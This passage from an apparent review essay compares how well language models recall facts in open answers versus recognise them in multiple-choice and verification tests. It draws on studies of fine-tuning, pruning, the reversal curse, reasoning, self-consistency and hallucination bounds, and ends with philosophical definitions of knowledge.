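| MMLU, non-medical | Multiple choice | 64.82 → 65.51 | 73.26 → 73.75 | 66.74 → 67.45 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 44.17 → 42.65 | 64.75 → 49.03 | 58.74 → 45.89 |

Open answers got worse in all three models. Multiple-choice scores rose slightly on MMLU but fell in all three models on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly 16 points on TruthfulQA, compared with about 10 on TriviaQA.

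These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also turned some of the TriviaQA questions into multiple choice. On the same facts, exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. This looks like strong evidence that fine-tuning left the facts in place and damaged only recall.

The wrong answers suggest a more ordinary cause: fine-tuning changed how the model replies. The researchers examined 300 TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 232 of them (77.3%), the problem was the format or length of the reply. A typical reply began correctly but ran on into an explanation. The model had learned this from fine-tuning, in which each MedMCQA training answer gave the right option followed by an explanation. If the sample is typical and few answers changed from wrong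 to right, other causes account for only about 5 of the 21 points that Llama lost on TriviaQA.

Chen and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they checked which token the model ranked first at the start of its answer. It was the correct one almost as often as before. If this also holds when the model writes freely, it still starts the right answer about as often but makes mistakes later in the reply.

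They then put four solved examples in the prompt, which restored the right answer in 270 of the 300 cases (90%). Only 232 of the cases were problems of format or length, so the examples must also have fixed at least 38 of the other 68, which include wrong names, refusals, and valid answers that exact match had rejected. Some real failures of recall were probably reversible, but they were a small part of the drop. If a model had graded the answers, as in the tests on WikiProfile, much of the drop might not have appeared.

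Fine-tuning also gave the models a lot of practice at multiple choice, which may have helped keep their MMLU scores up. Fine-tuning on open questions with short answers would show how much of the contrast depends on the training format.

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by training the model to keep its original predictions on 10,000 Wikipedia passages while it learned the medical questions. They excluded passages that contained test answers. Llama scored 51.62 on TriviaQA with this method and 43.95 without it, so the method avoided a little over a third of the loss. Ordinary training on the same passages lowered the score further, to 32.87. More factual text therefore gave no protection by itself, and unrelated Wikipedia sentences had similarly harmed recall of the invented facts. The method prevents damage rather than repairing it, so its success doesn't prove that the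 facts had survived in the model without it.

### Removing half of a model's weights

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, or setting some of its weights to zero. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and compared its answers before and after. In each of nine languages, they asked 200 questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Pruning made the open answers slightly worse in English and much worse in Swahili, which gave the researchers many errors to study.

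Each prompt also contained a passage with the answer, so the experiment tests reading more than knowledge stored in the model's parameters. It can't show what happens to that knowledge, but we can still use it to compare how the same damage affects the two formats.

Wen and colleagues selected the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form. For about 28% of these, the pruned model could no longer answer the open question but still chose the right option. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. For two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, it was 38.7% and 49.6%.

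To compare the formats fairly, they divided each drop in accuracy by the amount the format had to lose:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy)

In multiple choice, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. The starting accuracy was 65 points above the 25% chance level, so the 3.2-point fall is a relative drop of about 0.05. The relative drop was 0.21 for open questions and 0.10 when the model saw the options but had to write the answer itself. Unequal baselines therefore don't explain why accuracy fell more on open questions.

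### Is multiple choice just less sensitive?

Multiple choice could still be the less sensitive measure, because it leaves out the wrong answers that the damage makes more likely. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the model in the pruning study answered "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards. The grader marked the second answer wrong, although it is only less precise. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose the right option both times. But the wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, so the model never had to choose between "Around 1427" and "the 15th century".

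Suppose the unpruned model gives "Around 1427" a probability of 40% and "the 15th century" 30%, and that pruning swaps the two figures. The open answer changes from right to wrong, but the multiple-choice answer stays the same if the three other options have almost no probability. The passage makes the multiple-choice question even easier, since the right option will often be the only one that appears in it.

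Wen and colleagues repeated the test with wrong options spelled more like the right answer, and accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 82.1%. These options still came from other questions, so the repeated test doesn't answer the objection. A better check would include the pruned model's new wrong answer to the open question among the options. The model chooses the option it gives the highest probability, so it would then usually fail multiple choice whenever it failed the open question.

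This suggests a simple explanation for all the results so far, which is that every fact has a single strength in the model. In free recall, the right answer must be stronger than every other answer, while in multiple choice it only has to be stronger than the three other options. So a model that is learning a fact can pick it out in multiple choice before it can recall it freely, and a model that is being damaged loses free recall first. On this account, damage weakens the fact itself rather than blocking access to an intact copy.

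Evidence for a separate problem of access would be a result that a single strength can't explain, such as damage that harms recognition more than recall of the same facts. The smaller Qwen3 models come closest to showing this. Pruning reduced their multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as their accuracy on open questions, relative to how far each could fall. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that small models really lose the answers. Pruning may also simply have harmed small models more, leaving many answers too weak even for multiple choice.

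Other measurements in the pruning study don't depend on multiple choice. When the pruned model failed the open question but still chose the right option, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. For questions the model had already failed before pruning, the median was 17. The researchers also drew ten replies to each of a smaller set of questions. Pruning reduced accuracy on this set from 46.9% to 37.8% with greedy decoding, but the share of questions with at least one correct reply among the ten fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

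The answers were therefore still retrievable, but at least one correct reply in ten is a lenient standard. An answer whose probability falls from 60% to 30% will still appear at least once in ten samples 97% of the time. These figures show that pruning rarely removed an answer completely, but they are also what we would expect if it made many answers less likely.

A solved example in the prompt narrowed the difference between the pruned and unpruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have made the right answers more probable, or only shown the model what sort of reply the grader would accept. Grading probably matters a good deal, because even the unpruned model answered fewer than half of the open questions correctly when given the passage.

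### The direction of the question

How well a model answers a question about a fact depends on which end of the fact the question starts from, even when the answers are equally hard to guess, so a fact doesn't have just one strength. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked about B. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked reversed questions such as "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The models gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

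In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models that failed reversed questions in free recall could answer them as multiple choice, when the prompt contained both the name and the description. They could do this only if the name had come before the description in the training sentences.

The same contrast appears in milder form with the Wikipedia facts. GPT-5's pass rate on encoded facts fell from 82.9% on direct questions, which follow the article's direction, to 74% on reversed ones, and 12 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reversed questions. In multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

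Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one of them. They argue that if a model had learned just one direction, it should struggle with reversed questions in every format.

A multiple-choice question puts both names in the prompt, so a model can answer it even if it has learned the fact in only one direction. For example, the Wikipedia article on the band Love and Money names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson. Asked which band Paterson played in, a model that can only go from band to bassist can recall who played bass in each band listed and choose the one that leads to Paterson, without having to recall the band from his name.

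The studies with invented facts fit this reading fairly well. Berglund and colleagues measured the probability of each name after a prompt that contained only the description, so the model had to work in the direction it hadn't learned. Lin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which put the names in the prompt too, and models did much better. The two studies used different facts and mostly different models, so the comparison is rough.

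Models do not do well on multiple-choice questions after training on sentences that put the description before the name. They should if they could use whichever direction they had learned, because the questions include the description as well as the name. Lin and colleagues propose that models are biased towards starting from names when they recall facts. Such a model would make little use of a link from description to name, even when the question shows both.

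Cloze scoring could distinguish the two readings because it keeps the options out of the prompt. If the model has stored the reversed association but too weakly to produce it, Love and Money should still rank above the wrong bands. If it has learned only one direction, the ranking should be close to random, apart from what the model can guess from the question.

The difference of 9 points for GPT-5 is also small compared with the near-total failure on invented facts. One likely reason is that "reversed" refers only to the order in the source article. Other pages may state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order. For example, a biography of Paterson might say that he helped to form Love and Money. GPT-5 may therefore have seen many of these facts in both orders in training.

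The wrong options also affect the multiple-choice result, since some are easy to rule out, like Friends Again in the question about Paterson's band. The right answer to a reversed question often has its own Wikipedia article, so it may be a more familiar name than the answer to the direct question. The finding that reversed questions are no harder in multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that the model has associations in both directions.

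### Thinking before answering

A model that can't produce a fact immediately may be able to produce it after some written reasoning. In tests on WikiProfile, models designed to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know without reasoning. The leading models needed reasoning to access 10 to 20% of all facts.

Calderon and colleagues say that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest, which is true in percentage points. But a group of facts with more failures also has more room to improve, so the last column of the table gives each gain as a share of the failures. This calculation treats the net gain as the number of facts recovered.

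| Encoded facts | Recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, article's direction | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 19 points | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, most visited pages | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, least visited pages | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |

Reasoning fixes nearly the same share of failures in both directions. It fixes a smaller share for rare facts than for popular ones, so rare facts are harder to recall even with reasoning.

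Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains from reasoning. One is that reasoning makes replies more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by luck. They rejected this for models designed to reason, because these models gave the right answer more consistently with reasoning. Luck would also seldom be enough to pass, since a model that gets two of eight replies right instead of none still fails the question.

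Another explanation is inference. A model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played may work it out from knowing that the band came from Manchester and that new bands often played at the Boardwalk. The researchers prefer the explanation that reasoning helps the model recall a fact it has already stored. Their main evidence is that reasoning recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded.

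This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact about an obscure band probably knows too little else about the band to infer the answer. Inference would then fail on the same facts as recall. Calderon and colleagues partly concede this, but they consider recall the simpler explanation because none of the questions needs several steps to answer.

Reasoning could also help a model that can't recall a fact directly by letting it list several bands and then check each one, much as in the generate-then-recognise account of human memory. Once it has written "Love and Money", both names are in its context, and it can check the band in the direction it learned. The large gain on reversed questions fits this idea. Researchers could test it by counting how often the right answer first appears in the reasoning as one of several candidates.

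Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues propose two mechanisms in *Thinking to Recall*. One is a computational buffer, in which each token the model writes before answering gives it more computation, whatever the text is about. The other is factual priming, in which the model writes related facts that then act as cues. Priming resembles the experiment in which students remembered more words when they saw the category names.

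The results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers seem to contradict this. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, free recall changed by at most one percentage point in each of the six models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%, and GPT 5.4 mini from 30% to 31%.

The difference in baselines explains at least part of the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues used no reasoning as their baseline, so both results can be right if a short amount of reasoning provides most of the benefit.

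The facts also differ in how much a cue can help. Details about the early years of Oasis might help a model recall the Boardwalk. The closing value of the S&P 500 on one day gives only a rough idea of its value on the next, and one lottery draw gives no information about another. If priming is the main mechanism, it should help little with numbers like these.

Reasoning may also have had less to recover, because GPT 5.4's corrected gap on these topics averaged only about 1 point. Basketball scores from around 2013, where the gap was 18 points, would be a better test of whether reasoning has an effect.

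The rule that a model must pass all four questions about a WikiProfile fact also magnifies improvements. If reasoning raises the chance of passing each question from 90% to 97%, and the four results are independent, the share of facts counted as known rises from 66% to 89%. Davidson and colleagues asked one open question per fact, so the same improvement would have raised their score by only 7 points.

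In their training experiments, the models reasoned before they answered, yet they still recognised the invented facts before they could produce them. Using reasoning as a computational buffer therefore didn't close the gap by itself. Priming could hardly help, because a model that has just learned about Hoibalbali knows no related facts that could lead it to the name. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and bigger ones may make better use of the extra computation.

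For a direct comparison, researchers could ask the same model both sets of questions with reasoning off, low and medium. If recall of the Wikipedia facts improved from off to low but not from low to medium, the different baselines would be enough to explain the conflicting results. If recall of share prices and lottery numbers did not improve even from off to low, the kind of fact would matter as well.

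## When a model rejects answers it has produced

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In most of the failures described so far, the model instead recognises a fact it can't produce. Answers that a model produces and then rejects belong in the top right cell of the table of four outcomes. That cell should be empty if the generate-then-recognise account is right. If many facts fall there, recognition isn't just an easier version of free recall, and a recognition test will miss some of what a model can produce.

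### Early tests of consistency

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used the ChatGPT example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce a measure called generator-validator consistency. A model answers a question and then judges its own answer, and its consistency is the share of cases in which the two replies agree.

A model that approved everything would score 100% on this simple version, so the researchers added a random element. In some tasks, they randomly asked the model for a correct or an incorrect answer, and it had to approve the answers meant to be correct and reject those meant to be incorrect. In others, it had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. With these changes, guessing would score 50%.

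| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of up to five digits | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a new total | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Staying in character when the task conflicts with the character's beliefs | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |

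GPT-4 averaged 76%, but it did far better on trivia, the only task here about stored facts. For each trivia question, the model wrote a correct answer and a misleading one, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name. It then had to say which of the two was correct. GPT-4 went against the answer it had written as correct on only 4.7% of questions. Some of those answers may have been wrong, so it rejected a right answer on at most 4.7% of questions. Its verdicts were a little less secure than this suggests, because a guess would agree with the original answer half the time. A model that guessed on about 9% of the questions would also produce the 4.7% figure.

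The low arithmetic scores don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 rejected right answers. One problem starts from 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number that makes the total 52. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the model answers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52 and then judges that answer "False". This judgment is correct, because the left side equals 61. But if the prompt asked for a true equation, the measure counts the judgment as an inconsistency. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that rejects its own wrong answer from one that rejects its own right answer, and only the second case belongs in the top right cell.

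Consistency can also be high when knowledge is poor. A model that names the wrong author for a book and then confirms the name is consistent. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on only the cases where its own answers and verdicts agreed, which raised its average consistency from 60% to over 90%. The training used no correct answers from outside, so they had to measure accuracy separately. Accuracy also improved, but by much less.

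### Comparing models with people

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that models produce things they don't understand. They hypothesized that a model that writes answers as well as a person does will be worse than that person at picking out the right answer or at answering questions about what it wrote. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one design.

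"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing among them, and on 7 this was true of both models. The paper's hypothesis is about how models compare with people, so a model can support it even if it is equally good at writing and choosing. For example, a model that scores 90% on both supports the hypothesis if people score 85% at writing and 95% at choosing.

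The two scores also use different standards, because human raters accepted any suitable written answer while the choice test counted only the reference answer. The wrong options also affected scores greatly. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options summarized unrelated content, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Random guessing would score at least 20% on a question with five options or fewer.

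Most of these datasets test dialogue, summarising, common sense or reading comprehension, so they are poor evidence about whether a model rejects facts it has stored.

### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came closer to testing stored facts. They sampled several answers to each question from a model, then showed them all to the same model and asked it to choose the best. They compared the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random from the same samples. The table gives the results for five models on 17,944 TriviaQA questions, asked without supporting text.

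| Model | Random sample correct | Chosen answer correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 45.2% | 46.6% | +1.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 45.4% | 43.1% | −2.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.1 |

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on four tasks, covering trivia, mathematics, common misconceptions and following instructions. Having a model choose among its own answers gave a significant improvement in only 2 of 56 cases, both on TriviaQA. The researchers conclude that models aren't reliably better at judging their own answers than at producing them.

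But this test leaves little room for improvement, because choosing matters only when some samples are right and others wrong. Suppose a model's samples are all right on 50% of questions, all wrong on 40%, and half right and half wrong on the remaining 10%. A random sample is then right 55% of the time, and a perfect judge would raise that to only 60%. Jiang and colleagues also kept the sampling temperature fairly low, which makes the samples more alike. A small gain is therefore compatible with good recognition, as with the classifier in *Inside-Out*, which gained only 2.5 points from a thousand samples.

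The result for LLaMA-2 7B is harder to dismiss. The samples came in random order, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain it. Replies that named no option counted as a choice of the worst sample, but their average rate was often below 5%, which would lower the result by at most 5 points. Unless this model gave far more unusable replies than most, it tended to choose its wrong answers over its right ones. The larger LLaMA-2 models did not have this problem.

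### What newer models do

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Davidson and colleagues, who tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, distinguish three kinds of gap between producing and verifying. Factual gaps involve stored facts, computational gaps involve problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and aesthetic gaps involve judgements of quality. They argue that *The Generative AI Paradox* tested a different class of task, so its results need not conflict with their finding that models can verify facts before they can produce them.

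Their figures put an upper limit on the top right cell. GPT 5.4 rejected 18% of true statements about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, so it can't have recalled and then rejected more than 18% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Flash, the limit is 11%.

The actual shares are probably much smaller. Davidson and colleagues report how often these two models rejected the same true statement and how far that rate exceeded chance. These figures imply a typical rejection rate for the pair of about 4% for share prices, 13% for basketball scores and 25% for lottery numbers. The models therefore rejected true statements mostly about lottery numbers, which they could seldom recall. They made few rejections of any kind on share prices, which they recalled best.

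On this evidence, newer models sometimes reject facts they can recall, but not often enough to reverse the usual pattern, in which models do better on recognition than on recall. The early results that seemed to reverse it came mostly from reasoning, style and reading tasks, or from small models.

### Accepting an answer that is out of date

Recognition can also fail because a model accepts answers it should reject. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned their invented facts and trained them on new sentences that gave different answers. For example, if the models had learned that the drug Hoibalbali cured a disease, every new sentence about the cure named another drug.

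In free recall, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. In verification, they accepted the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They attribute it to the training text, which stated the new answer many times but never said that the old one was wrong. Similarly, a news article about a new chief executive rarely adds that statements naming the previous one are now false.

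Throughout the update, the models were as accurate as before on control questions, such as whether the invented drug cures malaria, so they had not simply become more willing to say "true".

For some of the facts, accepting both answers may not be a mistake. One of the original training sentences was "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and a disease can have two cures, so a model that later reads about another drug has no reason to reject the first. Accepting both is clearly a mistake only for relations that allow one answer at a time, such as who holds an office. The results would be more convincing if they covered those relations separately.

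A verification test that covers only the new answer would miss the problem. Free recall is a better test here because the model has to settle on one answer. A multiple-choice question that includes both the old and the new answer would force a similar choice.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a particular song held a particular position in a given week. Some of the false statements named another song chosen at random from the top ten. Others named the song that held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

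The models rejected false statements less often when the song came from a neighbouring week. In a statistical model that allowed for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejection were 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. If GPT 5.4 rejects a random song 80% of the time, for example, its odds of rejection are 4 to 1. A 42% reduction brings them to about 2.3 to 1, or a rejection rate of 70%. The effect was strongest for the weeks directly before and after, and had faded at a distance of five weeks.

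This resembles the result with invented facts, except that a new chart doesn't change which song was third in a given week in 2013. The models may have stored roughly when a song was popular and confused adjacent weeks. For Gemini 3 Flash, later weeks caused about as much trouble as earlier ones, which fits this explanation better than an outdated answer persisting. For GPT 5.4, earlier weeks caused more trouble, as one would expect if old answers persisted.

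Asking a second model only partly guards against false acceptances. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17.2% of the time, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Why a model may recognise a wording it rarely uses

A model can also seem inconsistent when it isn't. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A model should accept both terms, but nobody would expect it to use them equally often.

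*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* works out how the two tests should relate in an idealised agent. The agent is uncertain which answers to a question are correct. When someone asks for a correct answer, it gives only an answer that it takes to be correct, and when someone asks for an incorrect one, it gives only an answer that it takes to be incorrect. Three probabilities describe how it treats a particular answer:

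- p_V is the probability that it accepts the answer as correct.
- p_G is the probability that it gives the answer when asked for a correct one.
- p_G′ is the probability that it gives the answer when asked for an incorrect one.

Let u be the average probability that the agent chooses this answer from all those it takes to be correct, in the cases where this answer is one of them. Let u′ be the same thing for incorrect answers. Then

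p_G = p_V × u

p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × u′

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = u′ / u

The left side is the odds that the agent accepts the answer. If r is 1, these odds equal the probability of the answer when the agent wants a correct one, divided by its probability when the agent wants an incorrect one. A common expression is more probable in both cases, so its frequency cancels out.

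The next table applies this to invented figures, with r set to 1. It includes "stroke" as a wrong answer that the agent considers possible.

| Answer | p_V | u | p_G | p_G′ | p_G / p_G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 98% | 90% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 49 |
| Myocardial infarction | 98% | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 49 |
| Stroke | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 54% | 0.11 |

The agent rates "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as equally likely to be correct but produces the first 18 times as often. It also produces "stroke" more often than "myocardial infarction", although it rates "stroke" as probably wrong. A tester who ranked the answers by p_G alone would put "myocardial infarction" last. The ratio in the final column puts both right answers far ahead, with the same odds of acceptance.

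The paper assumes that r is close to 1 and notes that r is hard to measure. The assumption looks doubtful because there are usually many more wrong answers than right ones. If r were 1, an agent that took "heart attack" to be wrong would still offer it 90% of the time when asked for an incorrect answer. But r needn't be 1 for the ratio to rank answers correctly. If r were 0.1 for all three answers, the ratios would be ten times as large, but their order would stay the same. The correction becomes unreliable only when r varies a lot between answers to the same question.

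The theorem also has limited bearing on single facts. If a question has one right answer and the grader accepts every wording of it, an agent that takes that answer to be correct has no other correct answer to give. An agent that is 60% sure of "Oasis" will then answer "Oasis" 60% of the time. The popularity of particular wordings therefore can't account for much of the difference between recognising and producing answers to carefully screened questions like those in WikiProfile.

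The popularity of words also can't explain why a model would reject an answer that it usually gives. Since u is at most 1, p_G can never be higher than p_V, so the idealised agent must accept an answer more than half the time if it gives that answer more than half the time. The agent can recognise answers that it seldom produces, but the top right cell, for answers that it usually gives but rejects, stays empty, as in the generate-then-recognise account. A model with facts in that cell is therefore inconsistent.

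The correction also helps with real models, although they are not agents of this kind. In one test, Gemma 2 9B had to name examples of categories such as furniture. When the researchers ranked possible answers by raw probability, a right answer came above a wrong one in 66.9% of pairs. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability under a prompt that asked for an incorrect answer raised this to 81.2%. The model's own yes-or-no verdicts reached 94.9%, so the correction closed about half of the gap. It should help most on questions with dozens of right answers.

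Another correction, which takes less computation, divides by the probability of the answer without any question. It raised the figure for categories to 77.7%, but its results on programming problems were mixed. With Gemma 4 31B, it improved the ranking of correct and faulty programs from 65.7% to 72.9%, but the correlation with the model's own verdicts fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

### A lower limit on errors

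The theorem above concerns individual answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link recognition and recall over a whole set of statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from false ones can be expected to make such errors, because generating a valid statement implicitly requires judging whether each candidate is valid.

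Their classification test is a mixture in equal parts of valid statements, drawn from the training text, and false ones, drawn at random from all plausible errors. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The inequality is

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model produces a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of the training text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small in a base model, a model that has finished its first stage of training but hasn't been tuned further.

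Birthdays are a convenient example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the training text states everyone's birthday equally often and contains no errors. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | Classification error | δ | Lower limit | Actual generation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 80% of birthdays and guesses the rest | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
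| Knows 80% and says "I don't know" for the rest | 10% | 20% | Below 0 | 0% |
| Gives each person's right date 10% of the time and the same wrong date 90% of the time | 0.14% | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The first model spreads its guesses over so many dates that no date for an unknown person passes the threshold. It therefore classifies 20% of the valid statements as false. Valid statements make up half the test, so the classification error is 10%. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives a lower limit of 19.7%, just below the actual error.

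The second model avoids errors by not guessing. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, but this example's training text contains no such replies, so δ rises to 20% and cancels the limit. The inequality therefore doesn't imply that every model must make things up. Kalai and colleagues separately argue that models still do so after further training because scoring rules reward guessing.

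They use this argument to predict that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a base model's training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The third model almost never fails the classification test, but when it has to produce a birthday it is wrong nine times out of ten, and with greedy decoding it would always be wrong. It gives two dates per person a probability above the threshold, one right and one wrong. The test draws its false dates at random, so that wrong date comes up only once in 364 draws on average. The other false dates are easy to reject, just as a list of companies for the Volvo B58 is easier to choose from if it leaves out BMW. A good classification score therefore doesn't guarantee good recall, although a poor one does guarantee errors in generation when the correction terms are small.

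The inequality is also weak when there are few possible errors. A true/false question has one wrong answer for each right one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the lower limit can't be above 0. Kalai and colleagues use separate theorems for such cases.

Their classifier also differs from an ordinary recognition test. It applies a threshold to the probability that the model would produce a statement, whereas P(True) comes from separately prompting the model to judge whether the statement is true. A model could do badly on the first and well on the second, as Gemma 2 9B did when it ranked examples of furniture and other categories. We therefore can't use the inequality to predict how many facts a model will recall from how many it accepts in a verification test.

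## Which test should decide what a model knows

Two researchers can agree on every test result for a fact and still disagree about whether the model knows it, because one uses free recall as the standard and the other uses recognition. A third might require the model to succeed in every format and wording, and a fourth might deny that there is a single boundary between knowing and not knowing. Part of this disagreement is about what "know" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

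### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

| A model knows a true statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the statement and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
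| It believes the statement and has a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The statement is in its store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| It believes the statement as a result of aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| It believes the statement, and this leads to correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so differences of less than about 20 points between the groups could be due to chance. It also simplified the definitions. It didn't explain that the first one covers everything that follows from a statement, and the researchers suspect that the word "useful" in the last one misled some people.

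Most philosophers (54%) said that the models of 2024 didn't know anything, while 11% said they did. Computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Anyone who thinks that models can't know things will reject every criterion below, but can still ask which test best measures whatever models have instead.

The definitions rule out lucky guesses for several reasons. A lucky guess has no justification and is right only by accident, and it may not even be a belief if it is unconnected to anything else the person believes. But the definitions leave open whether a model has to produce a fact or recognise it. Fierro and colleagues treat belief as high confidence in a statement compared with its alternatives, which either kind of test could measure.

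### Free recall and the unconfident examinee

The practical argument for free recall is that people mostly ask chatbots open questions. A fact that never appears in the answers is no use to them, even if the model could pick it out on a multiple-choice test.

We don't normally judge people's knowledge by free recall alone, since someone who remembers a name an hour too late knew it all along. A defender of free recall can allow for such lapses by asking the model several times in different wordings. That doesn't help with facts that a model never produces but reliably recognises. For those facts, the defender has to insist that information nobody can get by asking isn't knowledge.

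The practical argument also applies to only some uses. For example, an editor who asks the model to find mistakes in an article needs it to notice a wrong date, which is a recognition task.

If free recall decides, a right answer should count even when the one answering has no confidence in it. The philosopher Colin Radford defended this view about people in *Knowledge, by Examples* (1966). In his example, a man who thinks he knows no English history is asked when Elizabeth I died. He correctly answers 1603 but believes he is guessing. He gets other dates right too, and it turns out he once learned them and forgot doing so. Radford argued that the man knew the date without believing it.

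Other philosophers rejected Radford's view that the man knew the date without believing it. D. M. Armstrong held that the man did believe it but was unaware of his belief. Keith Lehrer denied that he knew it, because having correct information isn't enough for knowledge if you can't tell that it is correct. Ordinary people seem to agree more with Radford. When Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel described a similar examinee in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013), most people said that she knew the date, and far fewer said that she believed it.

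A model that answers "1603" and then rejects that date in a verification test is in much the same position as the man in Radford's example. Anyone who goes by free recall has to agree with Radford and count the fact as known. But the practical argument for free recall gives them less support here than they might expect, because if half of the man's dates are wrong and he offers them all as guesses, his listeners have to look up every one.

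Radford's verdict also depends on the man's history. If he had never come across the date, 1603 would have been a lucky guess, and nobody would say he knew it. His answer would be the same in both cases, so even a defender of free recall needs some evidence of where it came from.

### Recognition and the "don't know" dispute

The case for recognition is stronger if we want to find out what a model has stored. A model can't keep picking the right answer over good distractors unless something in its parameters favours that answer. Gekhman and colleagues add that finding this out matters for safety, because information a model stores but doesn't normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal something sensitive.

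Political scientists have had a similar argument about voters. Jeffery Mondak claimed that surveys underestimate what people know about politics because some people guess when they are unsure while others say "don't know". He recommended questions that list possible answers and don't offer "don't know" as an option.

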